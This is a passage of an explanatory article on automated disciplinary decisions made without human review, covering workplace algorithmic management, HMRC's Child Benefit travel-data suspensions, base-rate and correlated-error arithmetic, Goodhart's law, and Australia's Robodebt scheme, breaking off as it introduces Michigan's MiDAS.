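# Automated systems that rank, reward and punish people without human review

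## What is an unattended disciplinary decision?

Governments, employers and online platforms use software to find people who may have broken a rule or performed badly, and sometimes to penalise them. A disciplinary decision is one that penalises a person for supposed misconduct or poor performance, for example with a warning, suspension, dismissal, debt notice or ban. It is unattended if it takes effect before any person has considered the individual case.

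In an invented example, a delivery company wants its orders to arrive promptly. Its software records how many minutes each courier's phone stands still during a job, turns the total into a weekly score out of 100, and ranks the couriers in each city. Those near the top get first choice of shifts. The software blocks any account that scores below 60 for three weeks running. One courier spends three weeks carrying meals to a hospital where two lifts are out of order, and he waits so often that his score stays below 60. At ten past three on a Monday morning, the software blocks his account and sends him a message generated from his record. Nobody at the company has written or read the message. He finds it at seven, when he tries to log in.

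The company's software is an automated decision system, meaning software that makes a decision about a person or produces a score or recommendation on which a decision rests. The system's objective, the goal its operator states for it, is prompt delivery. Its proxy measure, the quantity it measures in place of the objective, is minutes of standing still. Its threshold, the score at which it acts, is 60. Blocking a worker's account on a work platform, temporarily or permanently, is called deactivation.

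If the company meant to remove couriers who dawdle, the man at the hospital is a false positive, because the system flags him as a violator when he is not one. Lowering the threshold to 50 would spare some couriers like him, but it would also miss more who do dawdle. *The disciplinary power of predictive algorithms* (de Laat, 2019) describes this trade-off as a general feature of predictive models.

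The software in the example identifies people in the records as cases to act on, ranks them against one another or against a fixed scale, rewards some, and punishes others. An account of penalties should include rewards because both often depend on the same score. A courier who slips from the top of the list gets worse shifts and earns less, although nobody has warned him or accused him of anything.

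### Rank as reward and punishment

Ranking and punishment were linked long before software existed. The French philosopher Foucault (1977), in *Discipline and Punish*, traced the link through the schools, barracks, hospitals and workshops of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. He named three instruments of discipline. Observation makes conduct visible to a superior. "Normalizing judgement" compares each person with a norm, which may be a minimum, an average or an ideal. The examination combines the two and produces a written file, making each person a "case" that officials can describe, compare with others and correct.

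At the École Militaire in Paris, pupils wore epaulettes that showed their classification: silver for the "very good", red silk and silver for the good, red wool for the middling and brown wool for the bad. The classification also determined which punishments a pupil could receive. The schools of the Christian Brothers counted penances and privileges in points. A pupil who owed a penance worth six points could hand in a privilege worth ten and get four back. Foucault concluded that rank itself works as a reward or punishment in such a system.

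Foucault also set discipline apart from criminal law. A court decides whether an act is prohibited, while discipline penalises any failure to reach the required level, so a soldier commits an offence by handling his rifle badly. The courier is in the same position, since he broke no rule and only fell short of a numerical standard. The courier had less of a hearing than the children in an orphanage Foucault describes, where a tribunal met each morning, heard witnesses and let the accused defend themselves.

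Some scholars of surveillance think this picture is out of date. They argue that institutions now manage risk: they break people up into data, sort the data into high-risk and low-risk groups, and no longer address the individual or try to separate the normal from the deviant. De Laat disagrees. He argues that the institution first supplies a "target variable", the category to predict, such as a bad credit risk, so the norm exists before any data analysis begins. Developers then train the model on past cases until it separates those who conformed from those who did not. The model gives each new person a score, and the institution usually responds by looking more closely at that person. Sometimes it imposes a sanction on suspicion alone, as when a bank refuses a loan or an airline passenger has to go home.

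This seems right for institutions that can enforce a norm, and de Laat makes an exception for marketing, where nobody orders customers to do anything. He does see two changes from the older discipline. A predictive model can prompt action before anyone has broken a norm. It can also leave people without a reason. A soldier who failed a shooting exercise knew what to practise, but a person flagged by a model often cannot find out what counted against them. This second change depends on the system. Machine-learning models can be hard even for experts to interpret, but the rule applied to the courier fits on one line, so if he does not know it, that is because the company has not told him.

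### Six mechanisms of control at work

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor and evaluate work, and to reward and discipline workers. In *Algorithms at Work*, Kellogg, Valentine and Christin (2020) reviewed the research on it and grouped their findings into six mechanisms. They started from an older division of workplace control into direction, evaluation and discipline, in which discipline covers both punishment and reward.

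| Purpose | Mechanism | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Restricting | Food-delivery platforms limited what drivers could see about available shifts and orders |
| Direction | Recommending | Uber prompted drivers to go home after three passengers in a row reported feeling unsafe |
| Evaluation | Recording | Fleet systems logged truck drivers' speed, idling, braking and location |
| Evaluation | Rating | One company merged manager, peer and client ratings, with data on budgets and deadlines, into a single score per contractor |
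| Discipline | Replacing | Ride-hailing platforms deactivated drivers with low passenger ratings and acceptance rates |
| Discipline | Rewarding | Software gives rewards in real time for behaviour that matches a preset pattern, sometimes in the form of a game |

Recording and rating correspond roughly to identifying and ranking. Restricting and recommending mostly guide work before anything has gone wrong, but a restriction can also be a penalty. Some platforms punished workers by making their profiles very hard to find, which cut off their income without closing their accounts. Workers could also be removed for reasons that had little to do with misconduct. The freelance platform Upwork closed the accounts of people who regularly submitted proposals but won no projects.

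Employers ranked and dismissed people long before software, using assembly lines and rulebooks. Kellogg and colleagues argue that software draws on more kinds of data, gives feedback immediately where an appraisal might come months later, and is harder for workers to understand, partly because firms keep the details secret.

Estimates of how common algorithmic management is vary with the definition. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries and counted tools that only collect worker data, without processing it. By that measure, 90% of firms in the United States had at least one tool, against an average of 79% in four European countries and 40% in Japan. Across all six countries, 14% of firms had tools that sanction poor performance and 23% had tools that reward good performance. *Digital monitoring, algorithmic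 management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025), a brief from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, surveyed the working-age population. Software automatically allocated the schedules of 24% of EU workers and the tasks of 21%. Other forms, such as cancelling shifts because of a performance score, were much less common. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, found that most current tools assist managers and do not fully automate their decisions. Unattended discipline therefore appears to be uncommon among employers as a whole, though these surveys did not measure it directly.

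### Software, approval and standing rules

The phrase "the computer decided" can refer to three different arrangements:

- a decision made by software, which takes effect without anyone's approval
- a decision made by software with a person approving it, where the output is a proposal until somebody accepts it
- a standing rule, which people set once and software then applies to every case that fits, for as long as the system runs.

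An outcome can come from a standing rule and also take effect without a person approving it in that case, as the courier's block did. The company could have kept the same rule and still had a manager look at each block first.

Dutch student grants passed through several of these stages. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, describe how officials once knew most of the applicants and judged each one individually. Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store information and print letters. Standard letters required standard categories, which in turn required standard assessments, so officials had less room for judgement. By the early 1980s officials were still formally responsible, but in practice they pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed. After a new law in 1986, they no longer approved the computer's proposals. Clerks typed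 in the forms, the computer made and printed the decision, and a person assessed the application only if the student lodged a formal objection.

Meaningful human review is review by a person with the information, time, competence and authority to reach a different result. An official who presses a button to approve a decision without examining the case is rubber-stamping it, which falls well short of meaningful review. A reviewer who does examine the case may still show automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

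Automation went further with Dutch speeding fines, which are disciplinary decisions in the full sense. Until 1990, a police officer who stopped a speeding car could let the driver off with a warning, a prosecutor could reduce the fine, and a judge could rule on a disputed case. Under the system introduced that year, a camera photographs the number plate, police staff enter the data without considering the case, and a central collection agency's computers issue the fine. An official considers the case only if the driver appeals, which few do.

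Bovens and Zouridis describe a shift from street-level to screen-level to system-level bureaucracies. People are fully involved in individual cases in the first, partly in the second and not at all in the third. Discretion passes from the officials who decided cases to the designers, lawyers and IT staff who turn the law into software, because they have to choose what a vague term means, and each choice settles every later case of that kind. The designers of the student grants system had to make such a choice about travel expenses, and an administrative court rejected their interpretation.

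Suppose the courier complains and somebody at the company replies that nobody decided to block him. This is true of his case. No one considered his three weeks at the hospital, and the people who chose 60 had never heard of him or the broken lifts. They may since have left. In an old system, staff may not be able to say what the rule is. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020), in *Automated Discretion*, looked at the Dutch systems for child benefit and income tax and found the decision rules almost impossible to trace. The software had grown by additions over many years, and even IT experts could not separate the rules from the rest of the process.

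The reply is false as a statement about the company. Somebody chose to measure standing still, set the score and the three weeks, chose a block over a telephone call, and let the block take effect before anyone had looked. Managers who know how the rule works and leave it running are also making a decision. Zouridis and colleagues point out that formal authority has not moved, because a minister or senior manager still has to approve each new application that the engineers propose. When decisions are spread over so many people and years, the result can be an accountability gap, in which someone is harmed and nobody can be made to explain the harm, correct it or compensate the person.

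Someone chose the wording of a standing rule. An AI agent is a language model that receives a goal and tools, then chooses and carries out its own steps. An operator who told an agent to keep deliveries prompt, however, might never have set a threshold or chosen a penalty, which would make the claim that "nobody decided this" harder to dismiss.

### Why organisations automate discipline

The most obvious reason to leave out human review is volume. The Dutch tax authority receives about 11 million returns a year, and Zouridis and colleagues report that computers decide some 90% of them. Fraud-risk rules set the rest aside for officials. No agency could have a person check every return properly, so the realistic alternative is to look at each one quickly or check only a sample. Automated processing is also faster and needs far less paperwork.

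Employers also worry about cost, because small lapses add up across a large workforce. Foucault quotes an early writer on factories who warned that the slightest incompetence, repeated every day, could destroy an enterprise. Kellogg and colleagues report an estimate by the parcel company UPS that saving one minute per driver per day could be worth almost $15 million. Software can track single minutes across thousands of vans, which a foreman cannot do.

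Consistency matters as much, and decisions left to officials could be arbitrary. Dutch grant officials sometimes gave a young woman less than a young man because she could sew her own clothes. The head of the department occasionally decided that a student who arrived by car could afford to pay for their own education. Traffic police chose between a warning and a ticket based partly on the impression the driver made. A program with no field for sewing or manner cannot penalise anyone for either, and it gives two people with the same data the same result. Bovens and Zouridis also cite research in comparable agencies which found that the legal quality of decisions improved greatly when expert systems fully supported them.

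Managers in private firms report similar gains. In the OECD survey, 60% said algorithmic management improved their own decisions, crediting better information, more speed and greater autonomy. The survey recorded the views of people who use the tools and did not compare those views with how the decisions turned out. Managers in the United States commonly thought the tools reduced bias, while those in Europe and Japan were more likely to see no effect or an increase. Software removes the individual supervisor's prejudice, but a score based on customer ratings can bring in customers' prejudices, as Kellogg and colleagues note.

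The advantages are greatest where the law or policy already has an if/then form, the cases are numerous and alike, and a central body handles them all. Speeding meets these conditions, because a driver who exceeds the limit by 15 kilometres an hour owes a fixed sum whatever the circumstances. Such uniformity can also rule out leniency. Before 1990, a Dutch driver who convincingly showed that a traffic sign had been missing might have had the fine reduced. Bovens and Zouridis found that this was no longer possible under the automated system, because the law did not permit it and the agency had no means of doing it.

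## How does a goal turn into penalties that keep coming?

An automated decision system turns a goal into penalties through a cycle. Its operator sets an objective, picks a proxy measure, matches the data to named people, scores or ranks them, sets a threshold, and attaches an action to it. The operator then collects new data about the results to use in the next round. People make these choices when they build the system, and the choices together form a standing rule.

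HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, went through the whole cycle in 2025, when it searched for families who had moved abroad but were still receiving Child Benefit. The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending auditor, describes each stage in *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026).

| Step | What people settled at the start | What followed for each claimant |
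|---|---|---|
| Objective | Stop paying people who no longer live in the UK | The same goal applied whatever the family's circumstances |
| Proxy measure | Treat airline passenger records as a sign of where someone lives | Each recorded flight counted as a departure or a return |
| Matching | Link records by name, birth date, address and National Insurance number | Flights under those details attached to the claim |
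| Score | Count the weeks of apparent absence | Each claimant had a length of absence |
| Threshold | Twelve weeks | The Home Office passed HMRC the names at or above it |
| Action | Suspend payment at once and ask for proof of residence | Payment stopped, and failure to reply ended it for good |
| New data | Count ineligible claims and money saved | Each closed case added to the totals |

HMRC told the auditors that software did not suspend anyone. Staff stopped each payment themselves, following guidance, and weighed the evidence before a final decision. Even so, the earlier choices largely determined whose payments they stopped.

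The UK does not collect border-control data on people leaving, so HMRC relied on passenger details that airlines send before departure. These cover people who cancelled, and flight data alone cannot show that someone came home by ferry or train. HMRC knew of these limits, and in its 2024 pilot experienced staff first checked tax records for signs that a claimant was still working in the UK. This check removed about one match in eight before any payment stopped.

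HMRC dropped that check from the start of the process when it began the full exercise in August 2025, because the experienced staff were not available and it thought the check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them. The data also unintentionally covered absences over the previous five years, instead of the 12 months used in the pilot, and HMRC noticed only after the exercise had begun. The threshold was still 12 weeks, but a family could now reach it because of a long trip four years earlier, in some cases before the child was born.

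HMRC suspended payments on 23,794 claims. By April 2026 it had cleared 59% of them and found 38% ineligible, with the rest still open.

In that exercise, people counted the results and decided what to do next, but in other systems the results change the next round directly. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan and Elokda, 2023) explains runaway feedback with the example of police who may return to the same neighbourhoods whatever the actual crime rate. Officers record more crime where they patrol, and those records lead to more patrols there. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes several kinds of feedback loop. In one, a model learns from data that depend on its own earlier predictions. In another, a decision changes something about a person that later appears in the data. For instance, a courier with a low score gets the last choice of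 shifts, and the remaining shifts may involve longer waits, which lower his score again. However, Pagan and Elokda found that some loops can reduce bias.

### Why the cycle does not end by itself

HMRC's process ended a claim unless the claimant responded. A parent who had never left the country had to find return tickets, bank statements, a letter from the child's school and a summary from the family doctor. People who had travelled to countries in the European Economic Area received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. The totals for ineligible claims do not separate families who had left from people who never replied.

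An organisation can pursue less fraud or faster deliveries indefinitely, whereas recovering a single debt ends when the debtor pays. HMRC projected that its pilot would save £366 million over the five years to 2029–30, assuming it would find around 75,000 non-compliant claims.

Someone with both the authority and a reason to step in therefore has to do so. HMRC's internal auditors found that no single senior official was responsible for the exercise. Around mid-October 2025, a rise in calls from claimants alerted HMRC to the problem. It still opened 5,240 enquiries in the week beginning 20 October, more than in any other week, and didn't stop opening new ones until the end of the month. By then, journalists and a parliamentary committee were asking questions.

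Governments that abandon such systems have often faced outside pressure. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) lists 61 systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand cancelled, paused or banned, including Robodebt, Australia's automated scheme for raising welfare debts. Of the 31 already in use, 17 ended after critical media coverage and 18 after a government review or legal challenge, with some cases in both groups. The researchers relied on experts and public documents, so they were more likely to find systems that ended in a public row than ones officials quietly switched off. Their list also doesn't show how many faulty systems are still running.

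A faulty system can look successful to its operator, who often measures success by the system's output. HMRC tracked the number of non-compliant claims and the losses it had prevented, and it put the savings from the first rollout at £60 million. It did not directly measure claimants' experience and could not tell the auditors how long it took on average to restore a payment. It pointed to the low level of complaints and to the £3,200 in compensation it had paid to 51 people. Those figures depend on who has the time and knowledge to complain, and HMRC had also handled more than 22,500 calls. Likewise, if the company in the courier example judged its software by the number of accounts it closed, it would count the man at the hospital as a slow courier removed, and the error would stay in its records if he gave up and found other work.

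HMRC resumed enquiries in March 2026 with the employment check restored, at first opening only 50 a week. Claimants now have at least a month to reply before HMRC suspends anything. HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), welcomed the audit in a September letter to Parliament and defended using data against fraud and error, provided it is fair and carefully controlled.

### Fixed and relative thresholds

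A fixed threshold can become wrong when conditions change. Suppose the courier company set its pass mark of 60 when restaurants handed over most orders within five minutes. The restaurants then take on more customers, and waits double. Every courier's score falls and the software blocks more accounts because of the restaurants' delays, although no courier is working more slowly.

An algorithm can also perform worse in use than it did in a trial. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) used one to flag housing benefit claims for investigation; a flag did not lead directly to a penalty. According to *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024), a summary by the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, the department had justified the rollout with a pilot in which two out of three "high risk" cases were receiving the wrong amount. The Guardian's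 *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) reported that over three years of real use, two-thirds of the flagged claims were legitimate. Accuracy can fall like this without any change to the software, for instance if the claimants differ from those in the pilot or their circumstances change.

A relative rule avoids some of this trouble. If the company warned the lowest-scoring 5% of couriers each quarter, longer waits everywhere would lower all the scores and leave the ranking much as it was. But the rule would produce warnings however well everybody performed. With 1,000 couriers, it would issue 50 warnings a quarter, or 200 a year, even if every courier became 20% faster. No fixed target would keep a courier safe, because his result would depend on what the other 999 did.

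If all the couriers were equally good and only luck separated them, each would have a 5% chance of a warning every quarter. That comes to an 18.5% chance of at least one warning in a year (1 − 0.95⁴) and about 64% over five years. If two warnings in a year meant dismissal, the company would dismiss roughly 14 of the 1,000 every year for bad luck, and replacing them with equally good couriers would not lower that number.

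Amazon's warehouses have used a rule of this kind. A 2024 report by the majority staff of the US Senate's HELP Committee, which oversees labour policy, describes a weekly comparison among people doing the same job at the same site, in which the slowest 5% may face discipline. As of 2020, workers could be disciplined under this rule only if they also worked at or below half the expected rate, but the committee did not know whether that condition still applied. The condition matters because it means no one can be disciplined under the rule in a week when everyone works above half the expected rate.

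### Measures that people learn to satisfy

People also respond to the measure itself. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that measures of money stopped working as guides once central banks adopted them as targets. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) gives the popular 1997 wording of this observation, now known as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

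Couriers who work out that standing still lowers their scores can pace the lobby while they wait, which raises their scores without getting the food delivered any sooner. They can also refuse jobs at hospitals, which is worse for the company's actual objective. If warnings depend on how couriers rank against each other, those who go on waiting honestly then fall towards the bottom and receive the warnings.

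How much damage this does depends on how far the measure can drift from the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyse the problem mathematically. In simplified form, a person's measured score M equals their true performance G plus a discrepancy D:

M = G + D

If very large discrepancies between the measure and the goal are extremely rare, a very high score is still good evidence of good performance. If the discrepancy has a long tail, meaning that very large values turn up fairly often, the highest scores increasingly come from the discrepancy. A courier who paces in a lobby adds a little to it, while one who leaves his phone with a friend on a bicycle adds a great deal and may finish at the top of the ranking. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the tail of the discrepancy determines whether pushing the measure further is useless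 for the goal, which they call a weak Goodhart's law, or harmful, which they call a strong one.

Their model assumed that the discrepancy is independent of the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) dropped that assumption and showed that when both had light tails, dependence between them did not change the kind of effect. These results are about idealised distributions, so nobody can use them to predict how badly a particular workplace score will fail. They do suggest that an operator should worry most about a measure that a few people can inflate enormously.

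Some useful work is never measured. The conceptual paper *Algorithmic Management and the Future of Human Work* (Konjen, 2025) gives mentoring, informal leadership and creative contributions as examples. A courier who stops to show a newcomer the right hospital entrance loses points for it. The operator's own staff have similar incentives, since a fraud team judged on the losses it prevents has little reason to count the people it suspended by mistake.

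### Why most of the people flagged can be innocent

A system can wrongly flag only a small share of innocent people and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. For example, it might screen 100,000 people, of whom 1% are violators, and catch 95% of the violators but wrongly flag 2% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violators | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Innocent people | 1,980 | 97,020 | 99,000 |
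| Total | 2,930 | 97,070 | 100,000 |

The software flags 2,930 people, and 1,980 of them, about 68%, are false positives. Innocent people outnumber violators 99 to 1, so even a small percentage of the innocent is more people than nearly all of the violators. The operator can truthfully report that the system classifies almost 98% of people correctly, but someone who receives a penalty notice can't learn from that figure how often such notices are wrong.

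The share of flagged people who are innocent also depends on whom the operator screens. If 10% of the 100,000 were violators, the same system would flag 9,500 of them and 1,800 innocent people, so only 16% of those flagged would be innocent. A pilot on a high-risk group can therefore understate what this share will be when the operator screens everybody.

Before its Child Benefit exercise, HMRC estimated that the eligible claimants caught up in it would make up less than 1% of all recipients. About 6.9 million families receive the benefit, so even half of one per cent would be more than 34,000 families. The estimate also did not cover what share of the people suspended would be eligible, which turned out to be more than half.

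Repeated runs flag more innocent people. If the system runs every month and an innocent person has an independent 2% risk each time, the chance of being flagged at least once in a year is 1 − 0.98¹², or 21.5%. Among 99,000 innocent people, that comes to about 21,300. Over five years, each person's chance rises to about 70%.

An operator might try to protect people by waiting for a second flag before it acts. This works well if errors are independent, because the yearly risk of two or more flags is then only 2.3%. The courier company had a similar safeguard, blocking an account only after three bad weeks in a row. If innocent couriers had a 2% chance of a bad week, independent of other weeks, about 8 in a million would have bad scores in all of any given three weeks. But the hospital's lifts were out of order for all three weeks, so the second and third low scores added almost no new evidence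 about the man.

### When errors fall on the same people

Real errors often have a cause that persists. In the extreme case, the system wrongly flags the same 1,980 people every month. Only 2% of innocent people are then flagged during the year, compared with 21.5% when errors are independent. The total is still 23,760 wrongful flags, but each of the 1,980 people receives twelve. Their long records look like strong evidence of guilt to anyone who assumes that each flag was a separate finding.

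HMRC's errors depended on the routes claimants travelled. A claimant who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home through Ireland, across the land border, appeared to have left and never returned. The same journey would produce the same error the next year. The employment check also gave self-employed claimants less protection, because the records it relied on do not cover them.

There is direct evidence that different systems tend to fail on the same inputs. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) compared three commercial products for each of three tasks, recognising speech, facial emotion and the sentiment of text, using eleven datasets in total. On one set of spoken commands, the three products had error rates of 22%, 26% and 47%. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed together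 on about 2.7% of the recordings, but they did so on 12.9%.

*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) proposes measuring this by dividing the observed rate of total failure by the rate expected by chance. For those recordings, the ratio is nearly five. Toups and colleagues found that improving one of the three products did little to reduce total failure. On average, only 10% of the gain came from cases that both of the others had got wrong, although such cases made up 27% of the possible gains. None of the tasks involved penalties, and the researchers compared several products on one item, whereas a disciplinary system judges one person many times. The arithmetic is the same in both, but the size of the effect in discipline could be very different.

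Clustering takes away a penalised person's usual remedy, which is to go elsewhere. If several delivery platforms bought the same scoring software, a courier blocked by mistake on one would probably fail on the others. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) reviews work showing that a shared scoring rule can seem best to each organisation separately and still leave society worse off than a mixture of less precise, independent judgements. It also notes that many equally accurate models can give the same person different results. Which innocent people are penalised may then depend on which model a developer happened to choose.

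### Rewards that work as penalties

A score usually affects people while they are still well above the threshold for a formal penalty. Suppose the courier company pays £60 a week extra to the top third of its couriers. A man who drops into the middle third for eight weeks loses £480, which could be more than a week's suspension would have cost him. He receives no notice, and a lower rank rarely counts as a decision he can appeal.

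A worker may not even know that he has been penalized. Platforms change pay and the supply of work for many reasons. *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (2026), on app-based work in India, describes targeted incentives that companies offer at peak hours and in festive seasons to bring more workers online. One interviewee reported frequent complaints that newly recruited workers got more orders and better pay than experienced ones. A quiet week could be a punishment for a low rating, the effect of a promotion for newcomers, or a lack of customers, and a worker can't tell which without the platform's data.

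Responsibility is also harder to assign. A worker who gets bad shifts from a foreman can complain to the foreman's manager. On platforms, customers supply the ratings, which then circulate as rankings. Stark and Vanden Broeck argue in *Principles of Algorithmic Management* that this arrangement lets the operator deflect accountability, because the customers who rate workers are not its staff and have no delegated authority from it. That fairly describes how the ratings arise, but the operator still decides how they affect workers' shifts and pay. It could show workers that rule and let them challenge the result.

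## What happened when governments automated penalties?

Between 2013 and 2020, government agencies in Australia, the US state of Michigan and the Netherlands used software to pursue people they suspected of claiming too much in benefits. Each agency wrongly accused at least tens of thousands of people. The Australian and Michigan agencies removed officials from many cases, while the Dutch tax authority kept its officials but used a model to select which families they investigated.

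### How Robodebt created debts

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran a scheme, popularly known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid benefits. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, traced the scheme's history in the *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). The government had promised to reduce debt and be tough on welfare fraud. It expected the package containing Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly by comparing the income people had declared with what their employers had reported to the tax office.

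The department had made such comparisons for years, and each year picked out the 20,000 or so files with the largest discrepancies. A compliance officer then read each file, contacted the person and, if the discrepancy remained, asked the employer for more exact pay details. Robodebt treated the tax office's figure as in itself evidence of a debt. The department told people to explain the discrepancy online. If they didn't, or if the department didn't accept their explanation, the software divided the employer's figure evenly over the period the employer had given, which was often a whole year. The department wanted most cases to go from letter to debt without an official's involvement. From September 2016 it sent 20,000 letters a week, about as many as the files it had previously reviewed in a year.

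Averaging fails because Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. In a simplified, hypothetical case, a man earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses his job and earns nothing for the rest. He claims benefit only while he is out of work. The full payment is A$550 a fortnight, reduced by 50 cents for every dollar he earns above A$150 in that fortnight.

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights out of work |
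|---|---|---|
| Actual pay | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged pay | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit he received | None claimed | A$550 |
| Benefit due on actual pay | None claimed | A$550 |
| Benefit due on averaged pay | None claimed | A$125 |
| Supposed overpayment | A$0 | A$425 |

The man reported his income truthfully and received exactly what the law allowed. Averaging assigns half his wages to months when he earned none, which produces a debt of A$5,525 over 13 fortnights. The department could add a 10% penalty, bringing the total to A$6,077.50. Averaging is reliable only for someone whose pay is the same every fortnight of the period.

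Robodebt required recipients to show that they did not owe a debt, whereas previously the department had to establish that they did. Recipients sometimes needed payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had advised people to keep them for only six months. Some employers had since closed, and some people did not want a former boss to learn that they had claimed benefits. The department deliberately left its compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to reply online.

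Pilots in 2015 had shown that only about 40% of people made contact. The department used averaging when people did not respond, and could also use it when they replied honestly. Someone who logged in and confirmed that the annual total was correct was not warned that the department would then spread it over the year. By 27 January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

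Deanna Amato later challenged one of these debts in court. She and the government agreed on the facts in the Federal Court of Australia's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019). She worked at a café during the 2011–12 financial year, began full-time study in February 2012, and qualified for a student benefit from late March. Her pay for the year was A$24,811, an average of about A$954 a fortnight. The department assumed she had earned that average amount while receiving the benefit.

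In 2017 the department sent three letters to an address she had left in 2014. By then it had put officials back into the process. They rang her on two consecutive mornings in February 2018 and left messages, and one of them decided to apply the averaged figure 53 minutes after the second call. Their instructions did not allow them to rely on the income she had reported in 2012 unless she confirmed it in a conversation. The official who considered her case had to treat the average as accurate enough because she had not answered the telephone.

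Deanna Amato's debt came to A$2,754, according to *Deanna Amato's robo-debt case* (2019) by Victoria Legal Aid, whose lawyers represented her. She had received A$2,882 in benefit for the period. The department then took her tax refund through a largely automatic process. When a debtor was due a refund, the department's computers sent the amount of the debt to the tax office. After Amato went to court, the department recalculated her debt as A$1.48, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from automated systems.

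The Australian government unlawfully asserted at least A$1.763 billion in debts against about 433,000 people, according to Federal Court judge Beach (2026) in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. It collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. Some of these people may have owed money, but averaging alone could not show which ones.

### Five years of warnings about Robodebt

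Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A briefing told ministers in February 2015 that the plan would need new legislation. Within weeks, a proposal for Cabinet left out averaging and said no legislation was necessary. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) that Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officers while they prepared the proposal.

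The errors became public soon after the full launch. In December 2016 and January 2017, newspapers and social media carried many accounts of people with demonstrably wrong debts, some of whom first heard of the debts from debt collectors. One account described a young man's suicide. The social policy professor Peter Whiteford warned about averaging in 2017. But he recalled in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* that he had thought "they can't possibly have done that". The department paused the online system to repair it, and ministers defended the scheme.

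The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent official who examines complaints about the government, opened an investigation. Social Services sent him new legal advice supporting averaging. When he asked for earlier advice, officials sent the 2014 opinion and falsely told him that the department had since changed the scheme to meet the lawyers' concerns. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior official, had intentionally misled him. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the scheme's rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers used his report to answer critics from then on.

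People could appeal to a tribunal, and its members repeatedly set debts aside because an average cannot prove what somebody earned in a particular fortnight. Human Services complied with those decisions but kept using averaging in all other cases. It did not refer the early decisions to Social Services for a possible appeal, and because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, other recipients could not learn from them. In August 2018 an outside law firm sent Social Services draft advice that averaging was unlawful, but nobody had the advice finalised or acted on it.

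Two women, Masterton and Amato, then went to the Federal Court. In Masterton's case, which came first, the department recalculated her debt as nil, hoping to end the proceedings. It also sought an opinion from the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser. He advised in September 2019 that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence of steady earnings. Amato's case continued after the department had reduced her debt to A$1.48. In November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely on averaged income, and the court declared, with both sides' agreement, that such data could not prove her debt. This was almost three years after the first press reports and five years after the lawyers' advice.

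### Who paid for Robodebt

The government refunded what it had collected, cancelled the remaining debts based on averaged income, and paid about A$112 million under a class action settlement approved in 2021. The Royal Commission later uncovered evidence that the claimants' lawyers had not seen when they settled. In June 2026 Justice Beach set aside that settlement and approved a new one with a further A$475 million in compensation.

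About 125,000 people registered, according to SBS, the Australian broadcaster. If they all qualify, the average payment will be roughly A$3,500 after the litigation funder's A$35 million commission and small deductions. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) suggested fixed payments of A$750 to A$1,750 for most people who had paid averaged debts, or an individual assessment for those who could show greater harm. People can claim for psychiatric illness if a Robodebt contributed to the death of someone close to them. Services Australia expects individually assessed payments to start in mid-2028, 13 years after the scheme began, according to its *New robodebt class action settlement*.

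All of this is public money, and the consequences for the officials were mostly reputational. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Centralised Code of Conduct Inquiry Taskforce* (2024) reported on 16 inquiries into people who had worked on the robodebt scheme. It found that 12 current and former officials had breached the public service code of conduct 97 times, and it named two former department heads (Wong, 2024, *Calls for 'blinkered' robodebt officials to face music*).

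The anti-corruption inquiry found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It cleared four others, including Scott Morrison, who was social services minister in 2015 and later prime minister. The inquiry did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because key admissions they had made could not be used in a criminal trial.

### MiDAS and automatic findings of fraud

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used software called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide that people had committed fraud. If the agency received conflicting information about a claim, MiDAS could stop payment, set an overpayment and a fraud penalty, and send the claimant a questionnaire (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2023).

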